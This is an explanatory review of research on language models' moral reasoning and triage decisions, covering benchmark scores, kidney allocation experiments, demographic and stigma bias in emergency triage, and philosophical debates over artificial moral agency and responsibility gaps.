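Researchers scored 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the reasoning the models write out before they answer. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and 53% of those about identifying moral considerations. They did worst, at 48%, on explaining how competing considerations fit together. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reasoned about a disaster rescue, it made recommendations without the facts needed to support them, such as the physical conditions of the search. A model's scores in mathematics and coding did not predict how well it did on these criteria.

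These percentages are hard to interpret because experts also scored well below full marks. Two groups of experts wrote answers to 30 of the dilemmas, each about 500 words long and meant to be high-quality, and averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Nobody can cover more than 20 criteria properly in 500 words, so a model that misses many of them may still reason as well as a philosopher.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underestimates the models. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. For 100 dilemmas, they used the same automated judge to check whether the model's list included the point behind each human criterion.

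| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list | Score for the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The models evidently have a good deal of moral knowledge that they leave out of their written analyses. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Perhaps even weak models know nearly everything that philosophers would raise. Or perhaps it is easy to score well with a list, because a list can mention every consideration without deciding which ones matter in the case at hand. A written analysis has to decide some of this, and small models do much worse on those.

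Zhu and Lazar also found that, across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models raised 5,748 points that the philosophers missed, while the philosophers raised 2,542 that the models missed. Most of the models' extra points are about how to conduct an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, duties and roles alone, the totals are nearly even, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count advice about reasoning as a moral consideration.

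Their last argument is that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own rules. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The complaint is fair, but the revised benchmark hardly distinguishes between models, since the tiny Gemma 3 4B scores 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9. General criteria are also less useful in an emergency, where the right decision depends heavily on particulars. An answer could satisfy "considers which village is most in need" and still send the boat to the wrong village, such as the one that can call for help because it has the only working phone mast.

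In written dilemmas, models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers would. But someone has already picked out the facts in these dilemmas, whereas a coordinator during a flood has to do that without help. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to such structured cases, and add that scoring answers against criteria cannot show whether a model's recommendation follows from the reasons it gives.

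### Who gets the kidney?

Researchers can see how models weigh considerations only by making them choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney dilemmas from earlier surveys to nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One set was the 28 pairs of patients from Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange survey, who differ in age, drinking and general health.

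Every model agreed with the public about which two types of patient should come first and which two should come last, but there were differences in the middle of the ranking. People in the survey mostly put age ahead of drinking, but they would trade one against the other. The scores fitted to their answers imply that about 66% would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always favoured the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the one who rarely drank. Llama and Gemini would therefore give the kidney to a 70-year-old who rarely drank and had had cancer over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily, although about 81% of people would choose the 30-year-old.

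In rankings like these, one attribute determines the order and the others only break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, and many object to it because no amount of a lower-ranked value can make up for a little of a higher-ranked one. Two Gemini models reproduced the public's order exactly, so some language models can produce a subtler ranking. But a hospital would need to run a test of this kind to know which ordering it was getting.

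A second set of 14 pairs included each patient's number of dependants. When only that number differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants, while most people preferred the one with more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models matched the public's preference in this case, but their choices differed from the public's again when the patients also differed in age or drinking. A model can therefore share people's view of each attribute on its own and still combine the attributes differently.

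The models' answers also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models. The comparison is a little unfair, since it compares many people with one model that answered the same questions 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single model repeatedly, so its patients would face exactly this distribution. Consistency is partly good in allocation, but if many hospitals used the same model, a heavy drinker who lost out at one would lose out at all of them.

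The researchers then tested the models on the pairs of patients that had divided people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better off on every count, the models agreed with nearly everyone. On the disputed pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. One of those pairs had split people almost evenly, so disagreeing with the majority there is hardly a mistake. But the disagreements do show that the models' choices put more weight on outcomes than people's did.

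Developers can change these priorities with further training. Dickerson and colleagues collected judgements from 132 people, trained four smaller models on each person's first 30 answers, and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of the choices to 77%. A decision tree, a branching series of simple questions about the two patients, predicted 78% after training on the same answers. What the language model had learned about ethics gave it no advantage in predicting people's choices over the decision tree, which outsiders can read.

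### When models prefer a lottery

Dickerson and colleagues also offered a coin flip as a third option. People chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still far less often than people. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. After further training on people's answers, the models did choose the coin flip, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not.

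A later experiment, reported in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found almost the reverse. It tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Seven were run both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. In the scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B smoked, drank heavily or used drugs.

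Models and people held patient B about equally responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale, but they differed on who should get the kidney. Given a choice between A, B and a random draw, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A. Models using extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, and nearly all the configurations chose the random draw in almost every answer. The models also rated it more unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people.

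Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, which made the medical effects of the behaviour equal and left no other difference between the patients. The wording of the option doesn't explain the contrast, because the models still chose chance when it was called a coin flip. In the earlier kidney pairs, a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. Perhaps models consider behaviour when it affects the outcome but not as a ground for blame. A third scenario, in which smoking would complicate recovery from a hip replacement, fits this reading. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning favoured the non-smoker in 85% of these trials, though it had chosen the random draw every time for kidneys and lung cancer. But few models changed this much, and the average shift was not statistically significant. The two studies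 also used different generations of models, which may account for some of the contrast.

Hosseini and colleagues call the result a misalignment with human values, and it does differ from what most survey respondents wanted. But Emanuel and colleagues recommend a lottery between patients with similar prognoses in their Covid-19 guidance, so on this point the models are closer to specialists in medical ethics than to the public. Hosseini and colleagues accept that there is no consensus in favour of allocating by behaviour. Whether a developer should train the models not to use a lottery depends on whose view ought to count, and the experiment cannot settle that. A developer could probably stop them with instructions alone, just as DARPA's contractors steered models towards moral desert.

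Extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to the public. In five of the seven families it raised the ratings of responsibility, but if anything it moved the allocations further towards chance. More capable models may therefore not automatically move closer to people's priorities.

### Saying that a choice is hard

A model that cannot settle a choice well might at least warn people that the choice is hard. Wang doubted in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current models can do this. In a related experiment in April 2025, reported in *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek V3 three kinds of trade-off, 15 times each.

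A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In one tragic trade-off, the head of a company can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. Another is a choice between flood prevention and vocational training. The models rated how difficult each decision was and then chose.

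In earlier research, people found tragic trade-offs the hardest. The models gave tragic trade-offs an average difficulty of 4.7, routine ones 4.9 and taboo ones 2.3. They distinguished easy moral choices from difficult ones, but on average they rated choices between sacred values no harder than choices between ordinary ones. The results varied widely by model. GPT-4o followed the human pattern in 13 of 15 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only one.

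People split roughly evenly on tragic trade-offs, but the models picked safety or flood prevention in 52 of 60 trials, the other option in two, and neither in six. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models described the choice as agonising and then nearly always chose the same way.

That charge goes too far, because a person can find a decision painful and still make it the same way every time, as a doctor might who always treats the child first. Some of the agreement may also reflect a preference for whichever option comes first. The popular choice in both tragic scenarios was the first option. In the routine trade-offs, where no option should have had a moral advantage, the models chose the first option 26 times and the second only three times. Even so, a coordinator who reads that a model found a choice very difficult may be misled into thinking it could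 easily have gone the other way, when the model would give the same answer almost every time.

### One detail in the patient's record

The kidney dilemmas tested how models weigh differences between patients. Real hospital records also contain details that should not affect who goes first. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested the effect of such details in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They paired patients from the emergency records of two American hospitals who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one in each pair later got worse. A model had to say which patient should go first.

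*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models given neutral clinical information were well above chance at picking which patient would deteriorate. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made the models switch away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

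A model might have some reason to take frequent visits into account, if people who come often tend to be less ill. So the researchers also compared neutral wording, such as describing someone as an established patient with several chronic conditions, with stigmatising wording that expressed the same idea. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, although it added no information about the patient's health. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) likens this to the stigma that affects assessments by people. The models presumably learned it from text that people wrote.

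Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect in that study, but Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did find an effect of race. They took 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in a demographic label. Five models rated each version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The table shows how often each model's rating differed between the Black and the White version of the same patient, out of 1,440 readings per model.

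| Model | Readings in which the rating differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the models' answers vary a little from run to run. If chance changes are equally common in each direction, subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a rough estimate of the effect of race. The estimate is 2.6% of readings for Phi-4 and 7.0% for Mistral. General inaccuracy was a much bigger problem. On the 60 cases the researchers checked, the models matched the urgency level in the reference data only 35% to 44% of the time.

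The two studies may be compatible. Jarrett's team added details to the description of the patient who was about to deteriorate and looked for harm. A tendency to treat Black patients as more urgent would have moved such a patient up the queue, so it would not have counted as harm. This tendency also runs opposite to the SOFA score, which gave Black patients too low a priority. Nobody designed it to offset that error, though some might welcome it for doing so, and its size depends on which model a hospital buys.

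Wang and colleagues found that bias persisted in teams of AI agents, although developers sometimes hope that agents working together will correct one another. They built teams of five agents that discussed each case before committing to a rating, using four patterns of communication. The tilt towards Black patients persisted in all 20 combinations of model and pattern. Telling the final stage to be fair did not help, nor did removing the demographic words at that point, because the agents had already turned the bias into ordinary urgency levels and test orders. Giving the agents in a team different demographic versions of the same patient worked better. Where all the agents could read one another's answers, this cut the gap between the versions by 67% to 94%.

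A fair assessment of language models in triage also requires comparing them with other tools. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models worked better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or patients differed from those in the training data. Both problems are likely in a disaster. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a language model, which handles incomplete records better, and a conventional model, which is not affected by how a nurse words them.

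### Imitation or competence?

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. As Zhu and Lazar summarise the argument, current tests often show performance at most, and do not yet justify the greater confidence that competence would.

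How a model arrives at its answers matters most in a crisis unlike earlier ones. A model that has only learned what people usually write about ventilators may give excellent answers about them but poor ones about a shortage that nobody has discussed. There is more reason to expect good answers in the new case if the model bases its answers on the relevant considerations. That competence would not settle whether the model is a moral agent.

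Imitation is hard to rule out because so much of the moral debate is in the training text. Textbooks explain lotteries, triage and informed consent, and the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues came out in 2020, before developers trained any of these models. Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because a good explanation can accompany a decision that was based on something else. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning behind the random draws and found that models usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. That reasoning is coherent and may have produced the answer, but Wang and colleagues found that the record for each version of a patient looked defensible when read alone, even when the Black and White versions got different ratings.

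A better test is to change one fact at a time. Answers driven by relevant considerations should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. The models have done well on some relevant facts. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether patient B could have known that the behaviour was dangerous. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to patient A 37.4% of the time when B knew and 12.6% of the time when B had no way of finding out. People's answers hardly changed. The models responded to a consideration that most ethicists think important and that people largely ignored, although a model imitating a textbook on informed consent would do the same.

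Irrelevant facts can sway language models' judgements. Besides the triage results, Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is evidence that models are not consistently competent. It does not prove that they are worse than the staff they would assist, since people also take patients with stigmatising labels less seriously. To compare the two, researchers would have to give nurses the same altered records.

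SAPEA's claim about representation therefore needs narrowing. Models can put abstract values into words and apply them to a case without being given a formula, and when the case is written out they can do this about as fully as philosophers. They are less reliable at weighting those values, because the weights differ between models and sometimes change with a nurse's choice of words. The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2026. Later ones may be steadier, but they could still have priorities that nobody at the hospital chose. A hospital that replaced DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 would have gone from putting the young first to putting light drinkers first, and its managers might not have known that the priorities had changed.

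## Must a decision-maker be a moral agent, and can AI be one?

SAPEA's first objection would apply even to a model that ranked patients exactly as a hospital's best doctors would, because it concerns whether the decision-maker is a moral agent. A moral agent is, roughly, someone who can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do. SAPEA doubts that a machine can be one, relying on *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018).

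Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a machine that reasons about what is right without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. Their article is narrower than SAPEA's use of it suggests. They examine whether machine ethicists, the researchers who want to build such machines, have given good reasons for doing so, but not whether anyone could succeed. They find none of the reasons convincing and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

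The article does not object to AI in life-and-death settings. One of its examples is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that suggest a heart attack, and passes the result to the operator. Corti works in a moral setting but has no moral role, since the operator still decides and bears all the responsibility. A therapy dog in a care home is in much the same position, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. In the ventilator case, a predictor that only reports gains of 40 and 60 percentage points would have no moral role either. The article's argument therefore does not count against decision support, at least if the person who receives the numbers really makes the choice.

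### Are there good reasons to build moral machines?

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins's critique point by point. They think people should build artificial moral agents for some purposes but not others. The table gives each reason for building them, the objection to it, and the reply.

| Reason to build them | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable | Robots will work in hospitals and in war, but people can decline to give them a moral role | Some will have to choose with no time to ask a person, like a self-driving car about to crash |
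| They would prevent harm | Safety features do that, like the sensor on a lift door | Safety features cannot settle whose safety comes first |
| Complex machines are unpredictable and need a moral sense | People can confine them, as AlphaGo's developers confined it to a board game | Confinement would rule out many useful machines, and barriers sometimes fail |
| The public would trust them | It is unclear whether to trust the algorithm, its designers or the process, and hard to trust something unpredictable | People can trust all three, though moral reasoning might raise or lower that trust |
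| They would refuse immoral uses | A car that won't start for a drunk driver could trap a woman fleeing a violent partner | A car that could weigh her situation would do better than one that simply won't start |
| They would reason better than people | This assumes a known standard of moral truth, and good judgement may need emotions | A machine can weigh moral considerations in a split second, when a person can only react |
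| Building them would teach us about morality | People's moral reasoning has little to do with the ethical theories that programmers would use | Attempts to build them can reveal principles hidden in experts' judgements |

The argument about safety matters most for triage. A hospital cannot determine from sensor readings which of two patients should get its only ventilator. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for everyone who needs it. They think a machine may need moral reasoning when inaction would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medication. They limit this to cases where leaving the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

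A car with half a second before a crash meets that condition. A hospital with one ventilator usually has at least a few minutes, so the car is a poor model for it. Sison and Redín (2021) assess the whole exchange in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* and add that a machine faces such choices only if people put it in that position. A legislature could ban robotic triage nurses, just as it bans the sale of guns to minors. Sison and Redín are right that nothing forces a hospital to use one, but whether it should depends on the alternative. If 300 people call for rescue and five dispatchers are on duty, leaving every choice to a person may mean first come, first served, which Persad and colleagues reject.

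The objection about moral truth would apply equally to doctors. If nobody could call a machine's moral reasoning better without first establishing what moral truth is, nobody could call one doctor's triage better than another's. People who disagree about principles can still agree that some decisions are bad. Those who would save the most lives and those who would save the most years of life can both see that it was wrong for the SOFA score to overestimate Black patients' risk of death.

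*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers, who agree that research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile but on little else. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to make moral decisions within limits that people set in advance. Alan Winfield studies artificial moral agents to learn what moral behaviour requires, and is sceptical about using them in the real world. Susan and Michael Anderson, who pioneered the field, would keep people involved in some decisions, such as those where there is no ethical consensus. Ventilator allocation is one of those decisions, so even committed defenders of moral machines may not want a machine to make it alone.

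Another of the eight, Fabio Fossa, argues that an autonomous machine takes on a moral role if the task it takes over calls for moral agency when people do it. A hospital that describes its robotic triage nurse as merely safe and reliable would still be giving it a moral role.

### How much does moral agency require?

Part of the dispute is about what "moral agent" means. Formosa and Ryan use a four-level scale by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level covers anything with ethical effects, such as a kettle that can burn someone. The second covers machines like a cash dispenser, which pays out the correct amount without representing honesty. The third is the explicit ethical agent, which represents ethical rules or values and uses them to decide what to do. The fourth is the full ethical agent, which would also have consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. Formosa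 and Ryan mainly defend explicit agents without consciousness, because they think developers can already build simple ones.

That standard is easy to meet. They say a car would qualify, within its narrow domain, if it swerved towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because that would maximise happiness. An optimiser that assigned ventilators to maximise the expected number of lives saved, without human approval, would presumably qualify too. If so, knowing that a system is an artificial moral agent would barely help a hospital decide whether to trust it.

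The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took a similar view in 2004. As Formosa and Ryan summarise it, an artificial agent must respond to its surroundings, act without real-time human control, and adapt to new situations. Because none of this requires a mind, engineers can check for all three features from outside, and can monitor, correct or withdraw a harmful system without first settling whether it is conscious. Sison and Redín object that the features come in degrees and do not explain what makes an agent moral; a program that trades shares could have all three.

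Sison and Redín's own standard is Aristotle's account of voluntary action, in which an act starts from the agent's own will and the agent knows what it is for and how it will achieve that. They argue that machines have no will and choose only the means to ends that people have set. They also distinguish making something, where only the product matters, from acting, which makes the agent a better or worse person. A good chair is good whoever made it, but giving to the poor for publicity is worse than giving out of generosity, even if the money buys the same food. They conclude that machines can make things well but cannot act well.

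They also hold that only living, reasoning human beings can be moral agents, a claim that rests on Aristotle's idea of the soul. They admit that nobody can verify the soul empirically, so this claim will persuade few people who do not already accept it. The point about ends does not depend on the soul, but it needs refining, because a doctor who applies a state's crisis standards of care is also pursuing an end that someone else set. Unlike an AI, the doctor can object to the standards, or refuse to apply them and accept the consequences.

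### Can something without feelings act for moral reasons?

Several philosophers believe that moral agency requires an inner life. Sison and Redín report Carissa Véliz's argument that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, which in turn requires the ability to feel. Algorithms cannot feel, she argues, so they are not moral agents.

Robert Sparrow's version is about who is entitled to speak on moral questions. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes his remark that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". Sparrow thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. When a doctor tells a family that their father will not get the ventilator, they hear it from someone who could lose a father too, whereas a machine saying the same words has nothing at stake.

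Susienka also draws on Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued in their 2015 work on autonomous weapons that moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities: adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they fit together, perceiving facts as moral considerations, imagining moral situations, or having moral experiences. They thought machines could not have any of these abilities, even in principle. Language models now produce text that looks very much like adjusting principles to fit cases, so the dispute is now about whether they are doing this or only imitating it.

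Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it is imitation:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent with these abilities has the free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither ability.
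5. Therefore, language models cannot be morally responsible.

A thermometer that shows 22°C illustrates Keshet's idea of meaning. The number is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought meant something to them. In Keshet's view, a language model is like the thermometer. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question may get different answers on different runs by chance, but the model does not choose among them, because it never endorses one answer over another. Keshet thinks the same of reasoning models that draft several solutions and select the most consistent.

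The argument relies most on the claim that models lack these abilities, which is also the hardest claim to establish. A full description of how a model picks words would not mention reasons, but the same is true of a full description of how neurons fire. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, that human-like behaviour does not prove that a system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but the lack of proof does not show that the states mean nothing to the system.

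Keshet also points out that a model may produce arguments for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, as the repeated kidney surveys showed, but a hospital can remind a doctor of what she decided last week and ask her why she has now decided differently. A model can produce an explanation if someone supplies the record, though it is unclear whether that explanation would constrain its later decisions.

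Even if Keshet is right, the conclusion is about responsibility, not the quality of a model's answers. Keshet accepts that those answers can be right or wrong and that models may assist human decisions. People can rely on a tool that has no understanding, as a nurse does with a thermometer.

DeVita makes a different claim in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, that a machine without a social life would judge badly. In his example, a motorway pile-up sends more casualties to an emergency room than its staff can handle, and doctors must keep revising their priorities as patients arrive and deteriorate. He thinks the mix of medical and moral facts is too complex to compute, and that doctors cope because they learned morality by living among other people. He discusses an opposing proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, who would train a system on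 people's judgements about which features matter morally, correct those judgements for bias, and add explicit ethical rules. Researchers could test who is right by comparing a system's decisions with those of doctors, as they have begun to do with tests of moral competence. This would not test Véliz's claim, because a machine that felt nothing might still decide well.

### Whom can anyone blame?

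Suppose a system that learns from experience wrongly ranks a patient last, and the patient dies. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame. The designers did not program that choice, neither they nor the hospital could have predicted it, and the machine cannot deserve blame. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the choice. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, explains that Matthias saw only two options: accept such gaps, or give up the machines and their benefits. Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

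This argument counts against AI in triage only if it is wrong to make life-and-death choices in a way that could leave nobody to blame. Anyone making it also has to say which kind of responsibility is missing. A European Commission report on self-driving cars, which Danaher summarises, identified five separate gaps. In triage, there may be nobody to account publicly for the patient's death, nobody to blame for it and nobody to compensate the family. There may also have been nobody with a duty to prevent such errors, and nobody in the habit of taking responsibility for what the machine does.

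Law can close several of these gaps. A government can require hospitals to investigate and explain such deaths, make a named official responsible for monitoring the system, and set up a fund for families. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of a machine to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for a bite without controlling the dog's every movement. They accept that compensation may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. The Andersons go further and see an advantage in machines being unable to bear responsibility, because they want the people who design and build the machines to be blamed.

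Blame is harder to assign by law, but the gap in responsibility is smaller than it first appears. A hospital that never checked its system for racial bias is negligent even if it could not have predicted which patient would die. There is nobody to blame only if the designers tested the system properly, the hospital monitored it properly, and it still made a bad choice. A careful doctor can also make a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong, but unlike the system, she can then face the family and explain what she was thinking.

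### What does a refused patient deserve?

Susienka thinks that a patient who is refused life-saving treatment by a machine is wronged, even if the machine made the right choice and every expert agreed with it. Her argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. When a decision could end or ruin someone's life, this respect requires that it be made, endorsed and communicated by someone who understands what it means for that person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and argues that AI systems cannot do it because they have no self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.

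She thinks the wrong is greater when the decision-maker already has a duty to the person, as a doctor has to a patient. She also objects that a statistical system's verdict is about people who resemble the patient in a few respects. This distinguishes machines from doctors less than she suggests, since a doctor's prognosis also depends on what happened to similar patients, although a doctor can notice something about this patient that no record contains.

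Susienka says that her cases, such as medical treatment and criminal sentencing, are less urgent than those involving weapons or vehicles. In an emergency, giving some people recognition can mean that others die. Suppose 100 patients need ventilators and there are only 50, and that 30 patients survive if doctors choose who gets them but 33 if a machine does. If the doctors choose, the 50 patients who are refused get a human decision, but three more people die, and they deserve respect too. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks that people recognise what they lose by using it. She also accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer a machine to a human judge.

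The argument also applies less well to decisions made at a distance. A coordinator who chooses between plans A and C for a flood will never meet most of the people the boats fail to reach, and may not know their names. The coordinator can still understand that people will die and explain the choice publicly afterwards. But few of those people will get the individual attention that Susienka thinks a patient deserves, whoever makes the decision.

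Where there is time, a person might satisfy much of the demand without making the calculation themselves. Susienka objects to people passing on a machine's conclusion without making it their own. A doctor who checks the ranking, agrees with it, tells the patient and accepts responsibility is doing more than that. But Susienka doubts such checks would work well in practice, because there would be strong pressure to go along with the machine.

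### Should anyone have to bear the weight?

Danaher starts from the same facts about hard decisions and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He defines a tragic choice as one in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. His main example is the allocation of ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He uses an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why the unmet obligation remains after such a choice. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who learns that they married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday, but someone who wants to visit two places and can only go to one still wants to see the other. Similarly, a doctor who saves one patient still feels an obligation to the one who died.

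Some philosophers deny that these choices are tragic. They argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a doctor who cannot save both patients has no duty to do so. Others would add up the expected benefits and say that the larger total determines the choice. Danaher replies that these arguments rarely remove the sense of having failed someone. He thinks it is enough for his purposes that people experience the choices as tragic or are unsure whether they are tragic.

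People cope with such choices by pretending that there is no conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by taking responsibility and living with the result. Each has drawbacks. Taking responsibility can bring lasting guilt, and other people may punish the decision-maker unfairly for a choice that had no right answer. Passing the decision on moves that burden to another person, whom Danaher compares to the people who review disturbing material for social media companies so that the rest of us don't have to see it. He argues that a machine could make the decision without suffering. But doctors would be spared the burden only if everyone accepted that the choice was not the doctors' responsibility, which means accepting a responsibility gap.

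He limits the proposal to tragic choices, and only where people have good grounds to think that the machine is reliable and takes the competing values into account. Before they hand over a decision, people should also discuss openly whether it really is tragic and whether the benefits are worth the loss of human agency. If the machine then causes unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could pay the victims.

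The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they have a machine do it. Danaher answers that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it oneself would not have been, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold people responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

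Danaher is persuasive about the guilt of a doctor who had to choose between two patients with equally strong claims. But many of the failures in emergency tools were mistakes, not tragic choices. No obligations conflicted when SOFA scores were inaccurate for Black patients, or when Stanford's formula passed over the residents. If hospitals treated everything a triage system does as a tragic choice, they would excuse errors that someone should have found and corrected.

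Danaher's response to another objection makes this danger worse. Critics point out that designers must state trade-offs precisely to program them, so machines may make tragic choices harder to ignore. He answers that designers could build systems that balance the values without revealing how. That might spare staff some distress, but it would make errors like SOFA's harder to find. The relief would also go mainly to the decision-makers, while patients would still bear the consequences.

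### If the tool only applies a rule that people chose

A moral agent need not make the final selection of who gets a ventilator, but moral agents must be responsible for how it is made. Emanuel and colleagues recommend a lottery for choosing between patients with similar prognoses, although a lottery has no feelings, reasons or commitments and cannot be blamed. If only a moral agent could settle who gets a ventilator, that recommendation would be wrong. A lottery is acceptable because people chose it for reasons they can explain, and they remain answerable for that choice.

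The same reasoning covers a tool that applies a complete rule. Suppose a state decides that the ventilator goes to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most, and that the hospital must draw lots if the difference is under five percentage points. Software then compares the patients and, if necessary, makes the draw. It does not matter whether the software is conscious or acts for reasons, because the officials who wrote the rule supplied the reasons. People can blame the officials if the rule is unjust, the supplier if the software applies it wrongly, and the hospital if staff enter the wrong data. A refused patient has a weaker version of what Susienka asks for, because the officials knew that someone in this position would be refused but never considered this particular patient.

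Replacing the person who applies the rule with software still removes a safeguard, because software will carry out even a cruel rule every time. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. A doctor who has to carry out a cruel rule may refuse, and enough refusals may get the rule changed. But doctors' consciences catch only some faults. No single doctor, for example, sees enough patients to notice an error like SOFA's.

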